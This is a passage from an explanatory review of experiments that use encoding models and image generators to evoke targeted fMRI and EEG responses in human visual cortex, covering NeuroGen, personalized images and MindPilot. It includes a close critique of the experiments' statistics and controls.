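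Six new participants saw all 480 images in one session. Each image appeared for 2 seconds, followed by a 1-second gap. The images came in blocks of eight from the same set, with one repeated, and participants pressed a button when they noticed the repeat.

A companion paper, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized visual encoding model construction with small data*, describes the same dataset and places the second session about four months after the first. (The two papers disagree about how many images each person saw in that session, 128 or 336.)

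In all three target regions, images with high predicted responses evoked significantly more activity than those with average predicted responses, for both photographs and generated images. An encoding model based on eight people can therefore find effective images for other people. The test is fairly easy, though, because the best images for FFA1 show faces and many of the average ones probably do not.

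Comparing the best generated images with the best photographs is a stricter test of NeuroGen. Gu and colleagues made this comparison in the target regions and in other regions with similar preferences.

| Images made or chosen for | Generated images significantly better | Photographs significantly better | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFA1 (faces) | Anterior temporal face area | Medial temporal face area | FFA1, FFA2, occipital face area |
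| EBA (bodies) | Fusiform body area 1 | None | EBA, fusiform body area 2, medial temporal body area |
| VWFA1 (words) | None | VWFA1, VWFA2 | Three other word areas |

NeuroGen's images did no better than photographs in any region they targeted, and they did worse in VWFA1. Gu and colleagues attribute the VWFA1 result to the generator. The synthetic images for that region showed watches, bottles and speedometers with unreadable marks, while the photographs showed things like road signs. This is a rare case in which measured brain responses seem to reveal a specific gap in what a generator can produce.

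Generated images beat photographs in the anterior temporal face area and fusiform body area 1, but the photographs were the best ones for FFA1 and EBA, according to the model, and not for these two regions. There, they did not evoke significantly more activity than average photographs. Photographs chosen for each of the two regions would have been a fairer comparison.

Still, the high-response generated images also drew stronger responses than the average generated ones, so the regions were not responding only to the fact that the images were generated. Gu and colleagues suggest that generated faces are unfamiliar and may demand more attention from regions involved in recognizing people. If so, the anterior temporal face area may have responded to BigGAN's faces mostly because they looked slightly odd, rather than because they were optimized.

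### Encoding accuracy and the size of the gain

The gain from the high-response images varied between people and regions. Gu and colleagues measured it with Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average responses to two sets of images divided by the spread of responses within a set. For both photographs and generated images, the gain was larger where the group model predicted responses more accurately.

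It makes sense that a better model would find better images. But the researchers calculated the gain and the accuracy from overlapping data, so some correlation was inevitable. Suppose a model only predicts that one set of images will evoke high responses and another, equally large set will evoke average ones. Its accuracy, measured as a correlation, is then

r = d / √(d² + 4).

A gain of d = 0.5 gives an accuracy of 0.24, and a gain of d = 1 gives 0.45, even if the model captures no other differences between the images. The real accuracy scores also included images made for the other regions, so the overlap between accuracy and gain was only partial. People with cleaner recordings would also have had higher accuracy and larger gains. Measuring accuracy on a separate set of ordinary photographs would have removed the overlap, but not the effect of cleaner recordings.

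### Personalized images

People's responses to the same images differed considerably. Between any two participants, the correlation ranged from about 0 to 0.35, and it was usually lower than the correlation between one person's responses to repeated showings. Gu and colleagues therefore tried fitting an encoding model to each participant. Training a network from scratch would have taken far more data than they had, so they combined the eight existing models:

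r̂(x) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ · r̂ⱼ(x), for j = 1, …, 8.

Here r̂ⱼ is the prediction for person j in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Only the nine β values have to be fitted to the new person.

In the companion paper, Gu and colleagues tested this on the Natural Scenes Dataset by treating one person at a time as new. A model fitted to about 300 of the new person's responses, or 40 minutes of scanning, was not significantly less accurate than one fitted to 20,000 responses from 35 to 40 hours. But a simple average of the other people's models, which used no data from the new person, was about as accurate. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model has captured what is individual about someone.

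A separate test checked whether pairs of people with similar measured responses also had similar predicted responses. The correlation was 0.34 for the weighted combinations and 0.61 for the models fitted to 20,000 responses. A simple average predicts the same responses for everyone. The weighted combination preserves some individual differences, but it cannot represent a preference that all eight models lack.

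For the second session, Gu and colleagues made and selected images for each participant's FFA1, using models fitted to 384 images from the first session. Each participant saw images personalized for them, images personalized for the other participants, and some of the group images from the first session. The table shows differences in average response, measured in standard deviations. Asterisks mark differences that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

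| Region, from back to front | Own generated images minus group's | Own generated images minus other people's | Own generated images minus own photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occipital face area | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| FFA1 (the target) | 0.00 | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| FFA2 | 0.08 | 0.11* | −0.08* |
| Medial temporal face area | 0.21* | 0.18* | −0.01 |
| Anterior temporal face area | 0.12 | 0.13* | 0.10* |

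Personalization had no significant effect in FFA1, the region it was meant for. It seemed to help in regions further forward, where people may differ more in how they process faces, but the images were not optimized for those regions. The trend from back to front was not significant in a post hoc analysis (p ≈ 0.10). Personalized photographs had no significant advantage in any region, and they did worse than the group photographs in the anterior temporal face area.

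The comparison with other people's images is more reliable than the one with group images. Participants had already seen the group images in the first session, and familiarity could have lowered their responses. Other people's images were personalized in the same way, but for someone else. Still, the largest difference in the column for other people's images is less than a fifth of a standard deviation, in a sample of six.

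Later work from the same laboratory gives some reason to try again with a better generator. Chen and colleagues used NeuroVolve to optimize images for each of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, starting from the same 1,000 photographs each time. In all six regions tested, the best images for one person resembled each other more than they resembled the best images for other people. For FFA, pairs of people whose most effective photographs were similar also tended to have similar generated images (r = 0.80), but this relationship was weak for the place and word regions. These comparisons relied on predicted responses, and the participants did not see their personalized images.

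### MindPilot: updating images from EEG

In all these fMRI studies, the images were finished before the scan began. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, used EEG to update images while a person was watching. They did not try to make a response as strong as possible. Instead, they chose a target pattern of brain activity and searched for an image that would evoke something similar:

u* = argmax sim(f(g(u)), y).

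Here u is an image, g(u) is the EEG it evokes, and f is a network that turns the EEG into a list of features. The target y is also a list of features, and sim is the cosine similarity between f(g(u)) and y. In live experiments g is the participant's brain, and in simulations it is an encoding model that predicts EEG from images.

An iteration begins with a small batch of images. The program records or predicts the EEG for each one and calculates its similarity to the target, which serves as a reward. It then updates the score S of each of the best images,

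S′ = (1 − α) · S + α · reward, with α = 0.1,

and passes a little of that score on to similar images in the database. Images with higher scores are more likely to become parents. The program combines the embeddings of two parents, and a diffusion model (SDXL-Lightning) turns the result into a new picture. A Gaussian process, a statistical model fitted to the rewards so far, estimates which way to shift the embedding to raise the reward. The parents stay in the next batch, and the program adds some unused images from the database for variety.

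The published scoring rule favors high-reward images only weakly. With 600 images, every score starts at 1/600. An image that earns a reward of 0.9 ends the round with a score of about 0.08. The softmax function then makes it only about 8 percent more likely to be picked than an image that earned no reward. If the program follows these formulas exactly, most of the progress must come from keeping the parents and from the Gaussian process.

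### Simulated and live results

Most of MindPilot's numerical results come from simulations. The encoding models behind them predicted ten people's recorded EEG with a correlation of about 0.33, close to the estimated limit of 0.39 set by noise. Li and colleagues compared three ways of guiding the search over ten rounds:

| What guided the search | Similarity of simulated EEG to the target | Similarity of the image to the target picture |
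|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random) | 0.524 | 0.575 |
| Simulated EEG | 0.546 | 0.707 |
| The target picture itself | 0.544 | 0.784 |

Guidance by simulated EEG clearly beat random guidance, so the feedback helped. But the first and last rows differ by only 0.02 in EEG similarity, although their images differ greatly. EEG guidance also matched the target's EEG as well as guidance by the target picture did, but its images looked less like the target. Quite different pictures can therefore produce nearly the same EEG features, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation.

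In another simulation, average similarity to the target rose from 0.60 for random images to 0.74 after one step and 0.85 at the best step. Some of that rise would occur without guidance, because the best of many random images also scores higher than a typical one. Images are also easier to identify from simulated EEG than from real EEG. Li and colleagues' network f was much more accurate when they trained and tested it on simulated signals than on recordings.

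Ten people took part in the live experiments. In the EEG-guided task, each participant memorized a target picture for a minute and then viewed a series of images for 5 seconds each. The EEG guided the search, and participants rated how similar each image was to the target. The ratings rose over ten steps and correlated with the similarity scores calculated from EEG. Li and colleagues graph these results but do not state an average effect size. They left four of the ten participants out of the correlations because of poor recordings and did not report the threshold they used.

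In a second live task, participants rated how happy or sad each image made them feel, and the program used those ratings instead of EEG as the reward. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the search can follow a person's ratings, which are far less noisy than EEG, but it should not count as evidence that brain signals can steer a generator.

Li and colleagues included a run with random feedback in their simulations but do not describe a live one, so it is hard to know how much of the rise in similarity ratings came from the EEG. Participants knew the target and may have rated more generously as the session went on.

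### Fixed images and live updates

Images finished in advance are easier to test fairly. Researchers can show them in random order, repeat them and mix in controls, and the images were made without using the responses being measured. But a mistake in the encoding model remains in every image. Gu and colleagues could make one correction, in a second session four months later.

A live search can correct itself after every batch of images, but it uses the same responses to choose new images and to measure success. An image may survive because noise happened to raise the measured response to it. Images from late in the search are also always shown when the person is more tired or more used to the task. Showing the first and last images again afterward, in random order, would address both problems.

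According to *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (2026), the BOLD signal peaks about 6 to 12 seconds after the neurons fire. A live fMRI search could avoid most of this delay by working in batches, though the delay is often given as the reason such searches are impractical. At Gu and colleagues' pace of one image every 3 seconds, a batch of 40 takes 2 minutes, and waiting 12 seconds for the last response adds 10% to that time.

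The slow pace of fMRI experiments is a bigger obstacle. At 3 seconds per presentation, a search with 3,000 presentations would take two and a half hours. It would take less than 13 minutes at the pace of Wang and Ponce's macaque experiments, where a new image appeared every 250 milliseconds. Showing images faster in the scanner makes their BOLD responses overlap more, so the score for each image becomes less certain.

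EEG has no such delay, but a single response is mostly noise. Averaging n presentations reduces random noise by a factor of √n. In the dataset behind MindPilot's simulations, people saw each test image 80 times, which cuts the noise to about 11 percent of its original size. Showing every candidate 80 times would take too long in a live search. To keep processing fast, Li and colleagues also skipped the usual step for removing signals from eye movements and muscles, so the search could have rewarded images that made people move their eyes in a certain way.

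Adaptation is a problem with both methods, as it is in monkeys. Gu and colleagues showed similar images in blocks of eight, which may have weakened the responses, particularly to the high-response sets, and made the measured gains too small.

Attention can push the results in the other direction. People pay closer attention to a distorted face than to an ordinary one, and the button-press task in the scanner kept them alert but did not equalize their attention across images. In MindPilot's matching task, an image that resembled the memorized target would naturally catch the participant's attention. The EEG may then have reflected the moment of recognition, which is useful for finding the picture but is weak evidence of how the visual system responds to it.

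### Controlling for the generator's appeal

Any generator may produce images that excite visual cortex in general, for instance because they are colorful or strange. To separate this from the selectivity of the target, researchers can use the same generator and settings to make images for two regions, A and B, and show both sets while measuring both regions. If r_AB is the response of region A to the images made for region B, the quantity to calculate is

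(r_AA − r_AB) + (r_BB − r_BA).

Suppose region A responds at 1.0 to its own images and 0.4 to B's, while region B responds at 0.9 to its own and 0.5 to A's. The differences are 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 1.0. If A's images were also more vivid and raised both regions' responses by 0.3, the differences would be 0.9 and 0.1. The sum would still be 1.0, so the images' general appeal cancels out, at least if it affects both regions equally.

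Shinkle and Lescroart ran a version of this test with images made without a generator. They optimized images for five regions and compared each region's response to its own images with its response to the images made for the other regions. The difference was significant for FFA, EBA and a scene-selective region in the first participant, but only for FFA in the second. They then made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. In this group, the difference was significant for FFA, EBA and V3, an early visual area.

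Passing this test shows that the images suit their target, but a plain photograph of a face would also pass it for FFA. Finding out whether optimization adds anything beyond the category requires comparing the optimized images with ordinary ones of the same category. NeuroGen can easily generate such controls by keeping the category label and drawing z at random. Gu and colleagues did not include these images, so it is unclear from their experiment whether the gradient step improved responses beyond the effect of choosing the right category.
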